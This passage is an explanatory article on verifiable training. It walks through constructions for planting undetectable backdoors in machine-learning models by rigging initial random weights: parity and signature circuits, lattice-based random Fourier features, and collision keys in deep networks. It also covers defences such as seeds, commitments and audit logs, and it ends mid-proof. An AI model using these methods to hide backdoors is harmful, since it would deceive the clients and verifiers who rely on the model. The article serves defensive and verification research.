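# Verifiable training and backdoors planted through randomness

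## What a verifier of someone else's training run has to check

Verifiable training, a field between machine learning and cryptography, studies how a party that trains a model (the prover) can show someone else (the verifier) how it did so. This is needed because most organizations that rely on a model did not train it, and a dishonest trainer can leave hidden behavior in a model that otherwise works well. Part of the field deals with trainers who run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training uses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proving how a model was trained and verifying its training data among the unsolved technical problems of governing AI.

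*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the finished classifier on records that it kept out of the training set. This is a good test of accuracy, because a classifier that gets 95% of a few thousand held-out records right will get roughly 95% right on future customers of the same kind, and Snoogle will have trouble faking that result.

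The bank's random tests are unlikely to catch unwanted behavior on inputs that it almost never samples. If a fraction $p$ of inputs triggers such behavior, $N$ random tests miss all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the bank needs on the order of $1/p$ tests to have a fair chance of seeing one. Snoogle can make $p$ as small as it likes. In the simplest construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle sorts the numbers that make up an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits. It then adds a small circuit to the network that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even. If every group's result matches its bit of the secret string, the circuit overrides the network and returns an answer determined by the sign of one further number.

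An ordinary input matches all $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 50$, a million test records have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of activating the circuit. But anyone who knows the secret string can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. The input must contain far more than $n$ numbers, so this trick works better on photographs than on loan forms. In the bank's case, Snoogle could sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which of the last digits of their requested loan amount to change.

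Some organizations outsource training because they lack the expertise, and others because they lack only the computers, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out. A common current case is post-training, where an organization pays a cloud provider to train an existing open model further on the organization's own data. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) study this case in *OVIG* and note that the provider can save money by skipping part of the work, which gives it another motive to cheat. Benchmark scores can easily miss a backdoor in a post-trained model too.

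### Where random numbers enter a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are its weights. The standard way to set them is stochastic gradient descent. Training starts from some initial weights $w_0$. At each step the software takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's answers on them are, and works out for every weight whether raising it slightly would make the error larger or smaller. That list of slopes is the gradient. The software then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error:

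$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $g$ is the gradient on that batch and $\eta$ is the step size. The method is "stochastic" because each step uses a random batch instead of the whole dataset. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through the run) often has to include this optimizer state along with the weights.

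Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, survey the places where random numbers enter. Four of them matter most here:

- Initialization. The weights in $w_0$ have to be random, because neurons that start out identical receive identical gradients and never learn different things.
- Data order. The software shuffles the examples before cutting them into batches.
- Dropout. At each step a random set of neurons goes silent, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any few of them.
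- Augmentation. Random crops, flips or color changes make one training image serve as many.

Training with different random numbers produces a different model with nearly the same accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* shows this with 4,000 runs per setting.

The experiments in that 2023 paper varied one source of randomness at a time and held the others fixed. After 64 passes over the data, runs that differed only in their initialization had test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points. When initialization, data order and augmentation all varied, the standard deviation was 0.160 points. Honest training therefore produces many different models with about the same score, so the bank can learn almost nothing from the score about which random numbers Snoogle used.

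### Seeds, hashes and commitments

Computers usually get these numbers from a pseudorandom generator rather than a physical source. The generator is a program that starts from a short number, the seed, and computes a long sequence that looks random. The same generator with the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that if everything else stays the same too, the whole run repeats exactly. In practice, everything else seldom stays the same. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently, regardless of the seed.

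Most random number generators used in machine learning only have to be fast and pass statistical tests. A cryptographically secure generator meets a stricter standard: no efficient algorithm can tell its output from true coin flips. The difference matters when somebody has a reason to cheat. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 that a popular generator produced. This distorted, by a factor of up to 81, a procedure that uses random noise to certify how robust a model's predictions are. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, so passing such tests is weak evidence that nobody has interfered with a generator.

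A seed is useful to a verifier mainly because it is short. A trainer who supplies a list of a billion initial weights could easily hide a pattern in them. If the trainer must instead name a 32-bit seed for a publicly known generator, only about four billion sets of initial weights are possible, and the verifier can regenerate the one the trainer claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes requiring a short seed and a known generator. The trainer could still try many seeds and keep the one it prefers, but it could no longer design the weights itself.

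Verifiers also need a way to stop a trainer from changing its story. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Publishing the hash of a file is a simple commitment: the publisher can reveal the file later but cannot swap it for another. (If outsiders might guess the contents, the publisher first mixes in a random string, so that they cannot confirm a guess.)

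In most schemes, the trainer commits to part of the training transcript, which is the record of the run: the code and settings, including the seed, the training data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints. Much of the protection comes from when the trainer commits. A trainer that commits to its data before the run cannot later invent a dataset to fit the final weights. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its checkpoints before anyone draws the stretches of training to audit, so it cannot tidy up only those stretches. But a commitment shows only when the trainer fixed a piece of data, not how the trainer chose it, so Snoogle can still commit to doctored initial weights.

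### What it means to hide a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a model $h$ and outputs a backdoor key. The second takes any input $x$ and the key and returns a new input $x'$, within a small distance $\gamma$ of $x$, for which the model gives the opposite answer. If the model answers $+1$ or $-1$, then $h(x') = -h(x)$. Ordinary networks also have inputs where a tiny change flips the answer, but anyone can search for those. A backdoor lets its keyholder flip answers in a way that others can't, and it can exist even where honest training would have produced a model without such inputs.

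Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on what the defender can examine. A defender with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, while one with white-box access can see the full model, including every weight. Black-box testing misses the parity circuit described above, but white-box inspection finds it immediately because the extra circuit is visible in the network. A bank without experts can manage little more than black-box testing. A bank that has experts and lacks only computers can specify the architecture and training procedure, then study the weights it gets back.

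In both settings, the backdoor is undetectable if the defender cannot tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Cannot tell" again has a stronger and a weaker sense.

The stronger one, statistical undetectability, holds however powerful the observer's computer is. It requires a small total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose a loaded die shows six with probability $1/6 + 0.001$ and one with probability $1/6 - 0.001$, and is otherwise fair. Its distance from a fair die is 0.001, so someone who sees a single roll and has to guess which die produced it will be right at most 50.05% of the time. More rolls make the difference easier to detect. In a million rolls, the loaded die shows about 2,000 more sixes than ones, while chance alone typically gives a gap of around 600. For a model, the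 distance therefore has to be small for all the weights taken together, a much stricter requirement than a small distance for each weight. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) meets this requirement for a class of deep networks.

The weaker sense allows the two distributions to be far apart, provided that nobody can find the difference in a feasible time. Compare a million true coin flips with a million bits from a secure generator that has a 128-bit seed. The generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so the total variation distance is almost 1, and an unlimited computer could expose the generator by trying every seed. No efficient test does noticeably better than a coin toss. Formally, for every efficient test $A$, the difference

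$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{honest model})=1] - \Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]\right|$$

shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the size parameter. This is computational undetectability, and it always depends on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues are of this type. In one of them the rigged weights look like a round, featureless cloud of points except from one secret direction, from which Quanta Magazine likens them to a stack of pancakes.

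### How much the defender knows

If the bank has only the weights, no efficient test it runs on them will detect a white-box undetectable backdoor.

Suppose the bank also knows the learning algorithm and the training data, perhaps because it supplied both. This exposes crude tampering such as the parity circuit, which no honest run of the agreed algorithm would produce. It helps less against subtler attacks, because the definition of undetectability already compares the backdoored model with the output of that algorithm. In the 2022 construction with random features, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns into working code, Snoogle follows the bank's algorithm on the bank's data and rigs only the random draw. Seeing the random values afterwards would not reveal the backdoor to the bank, which would need to know where those values came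 from.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a signed entry for every update, with fingerprints of the weights before and after and a hash of the batch, and chains the entries together. The system then re-runs a random sample of the updates, 1% of them in the main experiments, to check that they followed the declared rule. This slowed the training of a model with two billion weights by at most 19%. The guarantee covers only the updates after a starting point, and the proof assumes that the verifier supplies that starting point. If the verifier instead accepted initial weights from the trainer without checking them, the trainer could start from tampered weights and still produce a valid record.

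The verifier is best placed when it also controls the randomness used in training, or at least has proof of its origin. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to arrange this: the verifier supplies the random values, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They concede that this covers only a client who buys raw computation. When the trainer also provides the expertise, it chooses the algorithm, and the client has no procedure of its own to check the training against.

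### Three questions behind "trained correctly"

The claim that a model was "trained correctly" runs together three questions:

1. Did the prover carry out the computation it declared?
2. Where did the random inputs come from?
3. Were the declared inputs harmless?

Snoogle can cheat on any one of these while complying with the other two. For example, it might slip a few hundred undeclared loan records into the middle of the run. The actual computation would then differ from the declared one, and re-running the right stretch would expose the mismatch, but that stretch is hard to find. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) acknowledge in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that their checks miss small additions of data and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

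Or Snoogle might run exactly the declared algorithm on exactly the declared data, but draw the initial weights from a rigged distribution. Every re-run would then match, and every cryptographic proof of the computation would verify. The bank is safe only if it also checked where the initial weights came from.

In the last case, the random numbers are genuine and the record is accurate, but the agreed dataset contains some planted applications that share an odd loan amount and are all labeled "approve". The model learns to approve applications for that amount. Checking the record against the run cannot reveal this, because the record is accurate, so the bank has to examine the data itself.

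Initial weights can fall under either of the last two questions, depending on what the trainer claims about them. If Snoogle says they are fresh random numbers, the bank should ask how Snoogle drew them. In post-training, the run starts from an existing model, which the owner declares as part of the task in Su and colleagues' scheme. A backdoor already in that model is then a harmful declared input, and using a perfectly random seed for the rest of the run does not remove it.

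## A backdoor planted only in the random numbers: random Fourier features, 2022

In the random-feature construction, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer of a simple neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

### Learning on random features

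The learning algorithm, known as random Fourier features, comes from a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. It produces a network with a single hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Neuron $i$ has a list of weights $g_i$, one for each of the $d$ numbers in the input, and a shift $b_i$. The algorithm draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every shift uniformly between 0 and 1. On input $x$ the neuron then computes a "feature":

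$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product: multiply each weight by the matching input number and add up the results. These random values stay frozen. Training only sets the output weights $w_i$, and the classifier answers with the sign of the weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(x)\right)$$

A network can learn much even when its first layer is random, because nearby inputs get similar features and distant inputs get unrelated ones. Averaged over the random draw, the product $\phi(x)\phi(y)$ equals $\tfrac12 e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2}$, which is half the Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity. With enough neurons, a linear rule on the features does about as well as a classifier that compares inputs using the kernel itself. For an approximation error $\varepsilon$, this takes roughly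 $d/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, times a logarithmic factor.

Snoogle's backdoor works with whatever output weights training produces, so training can use any method for fitting a linear rule, including methods designed to resist small malicious changes to the input.

### Noise with a secret direction

Snoogle needs lists of weights that look like normal noise but share a hidden pattern. These come from Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021.

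In CLWE, somebody picks a secret direction $s$, a vector of length 1, and then generates many pairs $(y, z)$. Each $y$ is a list of $d$ normal random numbers, and

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

where $e$ is a small normal error and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is just a uniform random number, unrelated to $y$. If $z$ kept its whole-number part, ordinary linear regression would find $s$ from slightly more than $d$ pairs. Dropping that part is what makes the problem hard. The scale $\gamma$ has to be at least $2\sqrt d$, so with $d = 400$ it is at least 40, and $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ typically ranges over dozens of whole numbers. The part after the decimal point then looks uniform to anyone who doesn't know $s$.

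Snoogle needs single vectors rather than pairs, so it uses a variant of the problem that keeps only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ lands near a chosen value. Bruna and colleagues chose 0, while Goldwasser and colleagues choose 1/2. Write $k$ for the vector $\gamma s$, which will be the backdoor key. Every vector $g$ that Snoogle keeps then has

$$\langle g, k\rangle \approx j + \tfrac12 \quad\text{for some whole number } j$$

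These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which Quanta Magazine compares to a stack of pancakes. With $d = 400$, the layers are at most 0.025 apart, inside a cloud several units wide. The vectors' average and their spread along $s$ are almost exactly those of ordinary noise, so spectral defenses, which look for directions with unusual spread, fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence of hardness that doesn't depend on cryptography. Earlier work proved, for closely related problems, that algorithms relying only on averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort. But a computer with unlimited power could find the layers from a polynomial number of vectors by trying every direction. The backdoor is therefore computationally but not statistically undetectable.

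The last step makes the key small. Snoogle picks a random subset of $d^{1/c}$ input positions, draws the weights at those positions from a layered distribution in that lower dimension, and fills in the rest with ordinary noise. The key is zero outside the subset. For an input of a million numbers and $c = 2$, the key changes 1,000 of them and has length $2\sqrt{1000} \approx 63$. With $c = 3$, it changes only 100 numbers and has length 20, but the guarantee then depends on a hard problem in only 100 dimensions. Snoogle therefore has to trade off making the change smaller against hiding the backdoor better.

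### Why adding the key flips the answer

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input: $x' = x + k$.

Take a single neuron, and suppose that $\langle g, x\rangle + b = 0.1$ and $\langle g, k\rangle = 7.5$. Before the change, the feature is $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1) \approx 0.81$. Afterwards it is $\cos(2\pi \times 7.6) \approx -0.81$. The cosine repeats after every whole turn, so the 7 makes no difference, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign. In general,

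$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x+k\rangle + b)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b) + 2\pi j + \pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

The number $j$ differs from neuron to neuron, but every neuron gets its extra half turn, because Snoogle drew all the weight lists with the same $k$. Every feature therefore changes sign at once, and so does their weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x+k) \approx -\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

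The classifier now gives the opposite answer. This holds for any output weights, so Snoogle can train them honestly. In an honest network, $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ could have any fractional part, and adding $k$ would scramble the features instead of reversing their signs.

The last equation is only approximate because the layers have some thickness. The error in the sum is at most about $\sqrt m$ times the largest deviation from a half-integer, and Snoogle can make the layers thin enough to keep this below any chosen inverse polynomial. The proof also assumes that the honest sum never comes extremely close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues note that standard attacks could flip the classification of inputs that violate this assumption, since they are so near the boundary.

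### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors, possibly in hundreds of dimensions. The first problem, GapSVP, is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a given lattice is below some length or exceeds that length by a large (but polynomial) factor. The second, SIVP, is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are all short, again up to a polynomial factor.

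If either problem has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm, then for every data distribution and every constant $c$ Snoogle can efficiently produce a network and a key such that:

- no efficient test distinguishes the network from the output of honest random-Fourier-feature training, even with white-box access;
- adding the key flips the answer on every valid input, while changing at most $d^{1/c}$ of its numbers and moving it a distance of $2d^{1/(2c)}$.

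The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the bank had an efficient test for the backdoor. Then anyone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first layer, carry out the rest of the training honestly, and run the test on the finished network to learn whether the vectors were ordinary noise or came from backdoored layers. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that an efficient way to tell the two apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. So the bank's test cannot exist if, as assumed, there is no such algorithm.

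The same argument explains why more openness doesn't help the bank. The random values in this algorithm are the $g_i$ and $b_i$, and these are already in the network as weights, so revealing them tells the bank nothing new. The bank could ask for the raw random bits behind them. But a common way to make a normal random number is to transform a uniform one, and Snoogle can run that transformation backwards to get bits that would have produced its rigged weights. (Requiring a short seed would block this trick.)

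A proof of correct execution doesn't help either, because Snoogle did carry out the declared steps. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client would also have to certify the randomness or supply it.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction, for networks whose neurons compute the ReLU function $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$, which is much more common than the cosine. The honest algorithm again draws the weights from a normal distribution and freezes them. It then uses the data to choose a threshold, and the trained network outputs $+1$ if the average of its neurons' values exceeds that threshold.

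This time Snoogle draws the weights with covariance $I + \theta\nu\nu^{T}$ instead of $I$, so they vary slightly more in one secret direction $\nu$, a unit vector with fewer than about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries. Finding such a direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of finding a few variables that together account for unusual variation. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input, which makes the inner products vary more. Because negative inner products still give zero, the extra variation raises the average output.

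For example, take an input of length 1 that is perpendicular to $\nu$, with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The standard deviation of the inner products rises from 1 to 3, and the average output rises from about 0.40 to 1.20. This can turn $-1$ into $+1$ but not the reverse. The advantage over an outsider is also modest. Adding 2 units in some other direction raises the average to about 0.89 because the input is longer, so the key helps only if the threshold is above about 0.89. Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to optimize this version and offer it as evidence that the approach is general.

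The backdoor's undetectability rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on $n$ points, each pair is connected with probability one half. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell such a graph from one in which someone has also secretly connected every pair within a group of far fewer than $\sqrt n$ points.

### The signature backdoor changes the model itself

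A third construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works with any classifier, but it isn't designed to stay hidden from a defender who can read the weights. It replaces the parity circuit described earlier with a digital signature scheme. Signing a message in such a scheme requires a secret signing key, but anyone with the public verification key can check the signature.

Snoogle treats part of the input as a message $u$, one bit as the desired answer $y$, and another $n$ bits as a possible signature $\sigma$. It then adds a circuit that checks the signature:

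$$\tilde h(u, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (u,y)\\ h(u,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle sets $y$, signs $(u, y)$ and writes the signature into the input, changing at most $n+1$ bits. A black-box test can detect the backdoor only if one of its inputs happens to contain a valid signature. Even someone who reads all the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. That is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

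The signature backdoor also protects its key better than the parity circuit, where enough triggered examples would reveal the secret string. Each triggered input is a signed message, and a secure scheme doesn't let someone who has seen many signed messages sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

But anyone who inspects the network can see the signature check, as with the parity circuit. Re-running the training would also expose the check, though it would not expose the random-feature backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a lattice-based scheme can do the check in four layers, with some neurons that compute sines. They think this would look more natural, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. Building a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable for a natural training procedure was an open problem in 2022.

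### Limits of the Fourier construction

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Almost all modern networks have many layers and train all of them, and this training could move the weights out of their pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2024 work that extends the result to other neural networks and language models by using obfuscation, a cryptographic method for making a program unreadable while it still works. Even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

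The key is also easy to expose. Since $x' - x = k$, anyone who sees the same input before and after the change can find the key by subtraction and use it on any other input. In the loan example, a rejected applicant who reapplies with a "cleaned" profile might give the bank both versions. The bank could then compute $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ for every neuron and find that the values all lie close to half-integers. This would essentially never happen by chance, so it would prove the tampering.

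A more basic problem is that an outsider can efficiently do better than the keyholder in the Fourier construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later noticed, as Bogdanov and colleagues report. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$, for some small $\varepsilon$, while naturally occurring adversarial examples need about $\sqrt d$. But the $\sqrt d$ figure comes from results showing that a random input is at most about that far from the boundary between the two answers, which does not rule out much closer adversarial examples.

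Suppose an outsider moves an input a distance of 1 in a random direction. Each $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ then shifts by a normal random amount with standard deviation 1. The cosine ignores whole turns, and the leftover fraction of a turn is almost uniform, so the new features are almost unrelated to the old ones. The classifier's answer should therefore flip about half the time. Since the key has length at least 2, anyone with a copy of the network should be able to find a change smaller than the key that flips the answer within a few tries.

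This leaves the undetectability proof intact, but it greatly weakens the claim that the backdoor gives Snoogle a special power. The key still gives Snoogle an advantage over people who cannot query the model. A loan applicant without that access would have to guess which change to make, whereas Snoogle's change works the first time. Goldwasser and colleagues also concluded that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying any model as robust. If honest training always produced robust models and a backdoored model looked the same, no efficient test could certify robustness. The Fourier network is a poor example of this, since even its honest version isn't robust at the relevant distance. The signature backdoor is a better example, but only when the defender lacks white-box access.

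### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

Two claimed breakthroughs would have undermined the lattice assumption behind the theorem. In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices, the problems the theorem relies on. Reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw, as Schneier recounts in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have led to efficient algorithms for lattice problems. That paper also had critical errors, according to an update that fprox added to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (2026) less than two weeks later. Even if either claim had held up, the bank would not automatically have gained a working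 test, especially without a quantum computer.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports. Quasi-polynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption efficient. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard at the sizes in use, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Even the smallest versions would take more than $2^{1000}$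 quantum operations to break.

The Fourier backdoor needs short vectors to be hard to find in arbitrary lattices, not in structured ones, and Anthropic reported no new attack on unstructured lattices. In its announcement, which ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. If anything, the assumption behind the backdoor was more credible after November than before. Even a quasi-polynomial attack on all lattices wouldn't contradict the assumption as stated, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. But Snoogle would then have to hide its layers in many more dimensions, which would make the key longer.

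On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods, but they say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Their statement is indirect evidence that the lattice assumption still holds. An efficient algorithm for all lattices would also work on structured ones and could well threaten the standards, depending on how closely it approximated the shortest vector.

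The signature backdoor is less exposed to any single discovery, because Snoogle can use any secure signature scheme. But if researchers broke the scheme used in a particular model, outsiders could forge triggers for that model. This is a realistic worry. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The ReLU backdoor is based on a graph problem, so even a complete break of lattice cryptography would not by itself give the bank a way to detect it.

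## Statistically hidden backdoors in the first layer of deep networks, 2026

The random-feature backdoor of 2022 works in networks with one hidden layer, and a computer with unlimited power could find it. For a class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that even such a computer could not find. Snoogle again tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer and trains everything else honestly. The key lets Snoogle change an input while barely changing the network's output, whereas the 2022 key flips the network's answer.

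### Three constraints on the network

The theorem covers networks of the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$. Here $A$ is the first layer, a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $g$ stands for all the later layers together. The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer is random, frozen and compressing. Its entries are independent normal numbers, training never changes them, and $m$ is smaller than $n$.
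- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random compressing matrix is a standard tool for reducing the size of data. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, it turns a change $v$ in the input into a change of length about $\sqrt m\,\|v\|$, whatever the direction of $v$, so inputs far apart stay far apart. Freezing the matrix matters because ordinary gradient steps would disturb the pattern Snoogle hides in it.

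The second constraint means that for some positive constants $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$, all $u$ and $v$ satisfy

$$\alpha'\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta'\|u-v\|$$

The upper limit ensures that two inputs that nearly coincide after the first layer still nearly coincide at the output. The lower limit stops outsiders from finding such pairs more easily in the later layers. The usual ReLU function violates the lower limit because it turns all negative numbers into zero. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01, satisfies it.

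No later layer may compress its input either. This rules out most classifiers, including the bank's loan model, which reduces an application to one answer. Snoogle could hide the same matrix in the loan model just as well, but the key would be of little use there, since anyone can find two different applications that both get approved.

The third constraint is also essential. Because $A$ has more columns than rows, anyone can use elementary linear algebra to find a nonzero $v$ with $Av = 0$. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, they could then add $v$ to an input without changing the output. Rounding $v$ to small whole numbers makes $Av$ nonzero, and finding a nonzero $v$ with small whole-number entries that keeps $Av$ close to zero is a hard problem.

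### Collisions between distant inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ a $\delta$-collision if $\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta$. Snoogle's key is a vector $z$ of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost zero. Adding the key to any input produces a collision, because

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

In a collision, a large change to the input causes hardly any change in the output. Most research on adversarial examples concerns the opposite failure, in which a small input change causes a large output change. A change can be large in total length and still be invisible. If every pixel of a photograph changes by 1 on a scale of 255, nobody can see the difference, but the change has length $\sqrt n$, and an honest matrix would turn it into an output change of about $\sqrt{mn}$. Snoogle can also add a multiple of the key, which makes the change visible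 and increases the leftover error in proportion.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that an attacker could use collisions to cause false matches, or to prevent true ones, in sensitive systems. For example, if the bank detected altered document scans by comparing the network's outputs before and after, it would miss an alteration that adds a multiple of the key. But the key is a random pattern of signs, so this alteration looks like noise, and it's not obvious what Snoogle would gain from it. The key doesn't let Snoogle pick the output or turn a rejection into an approval. It's an open question whether a trainer could hide a stronger kind of control in the same way.

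The same construction can be used benignly to prove who trained a model. The trainer publishes $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output on $z$ and on the all-zero input. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a vector. As in the 2022 construction, though, Snoogle reveals the backdoor if the bank ever sees an input both with and without the key.

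### Choosing the key before the matrix

Snoogle could not find a good key for a matrix that somebody else had drawn. It therefore works in the reverse order:

1. Pick the sign vector $z$ uniformly at random.
2. For each row, draw a tiny target $b$ from a normal distribution with variance $n$, cut off so that $|b| \le \kappa\sqrt n$.
3. Draw the row $a$ from the normal distribution, conditioned on $\langle a, z\rangle = b$.

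The parameter $\kappa$ controls how nearly the key cancels. The third step is easy. Snoogle draws an ordinary normal row $r$ and corrects it slightly along $z$:

$$a = r + \frac{b - \langle r, z\rangle}{n}\, z$$

For example, suppose a row of four weights is $r = (0.5, -1.2, 0.3, 0.9)$, with $z = (+1,-1,+1,-1)$ and a target of zero for the product $\langle r, z\rangle$. The product is 1.1, so Snoogle moves each weight by $1.1/4 = 0.275$, down where $z$ is $+1$ and up where it is $-1$. The new row is $(0.225, -0.925, 0.025, 1.175)$, and its product with $z$ is zero.

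The correction is much smaller in longer rows. The product of a normal row with $z$ is typically around $\sqrt n$, so each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$. With 784 inputs this is about 0.036, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

### Why the matrix still looks Gaussian

Honest matrices also contain vectors like $z$. For a given sign vector and an honest row, the product is below $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size with probability about $0.8\kappa$. There are $2^n$ sign vectors and $m$ rows, so the average number of sign vectors that meet this bound for every row is about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$. This is at least 1 when $\kappa$ is at least roughly $1.25 \times 2^{-n/m}$. With 256 rows, 784 columns and $\kappa = 0.24$, an honest matrix has about $10^{51}$ of these vectors on average. A computer with unlimited power could find one by brute force, but finding one would not show that Snoogle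 planted a backdoor.

Snoogle's matrices still don't have exactly the right distribution. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that work for $A$. A matrix with twice the average number of solutions can be generated from twice as many keys, so it comes up twice as often as it should. In general, the planted density is the honest density times $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$, so the two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of solutions. The total variation distance is half the average relative deviation of $N$ from its mean, so the proof has to show that $N$ is rarely far from its mean.

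This comes down to counting pairs of sign vectors. Two random sign vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a correlation $\rho$ of around $1/\sqrt n$. When one of them has a tiny product with a row, the other is slightly more likely to have one too, by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx 1 + \rho^2/2$. Over $m$ rows these factors multiply to roughly $1 + m/(2n)$ on average. The number of solutions therefore varies by a fraction of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The full proof also has to deal with pairs that are almost equal or almost opposite, which adds a logarithm and a small extra term:

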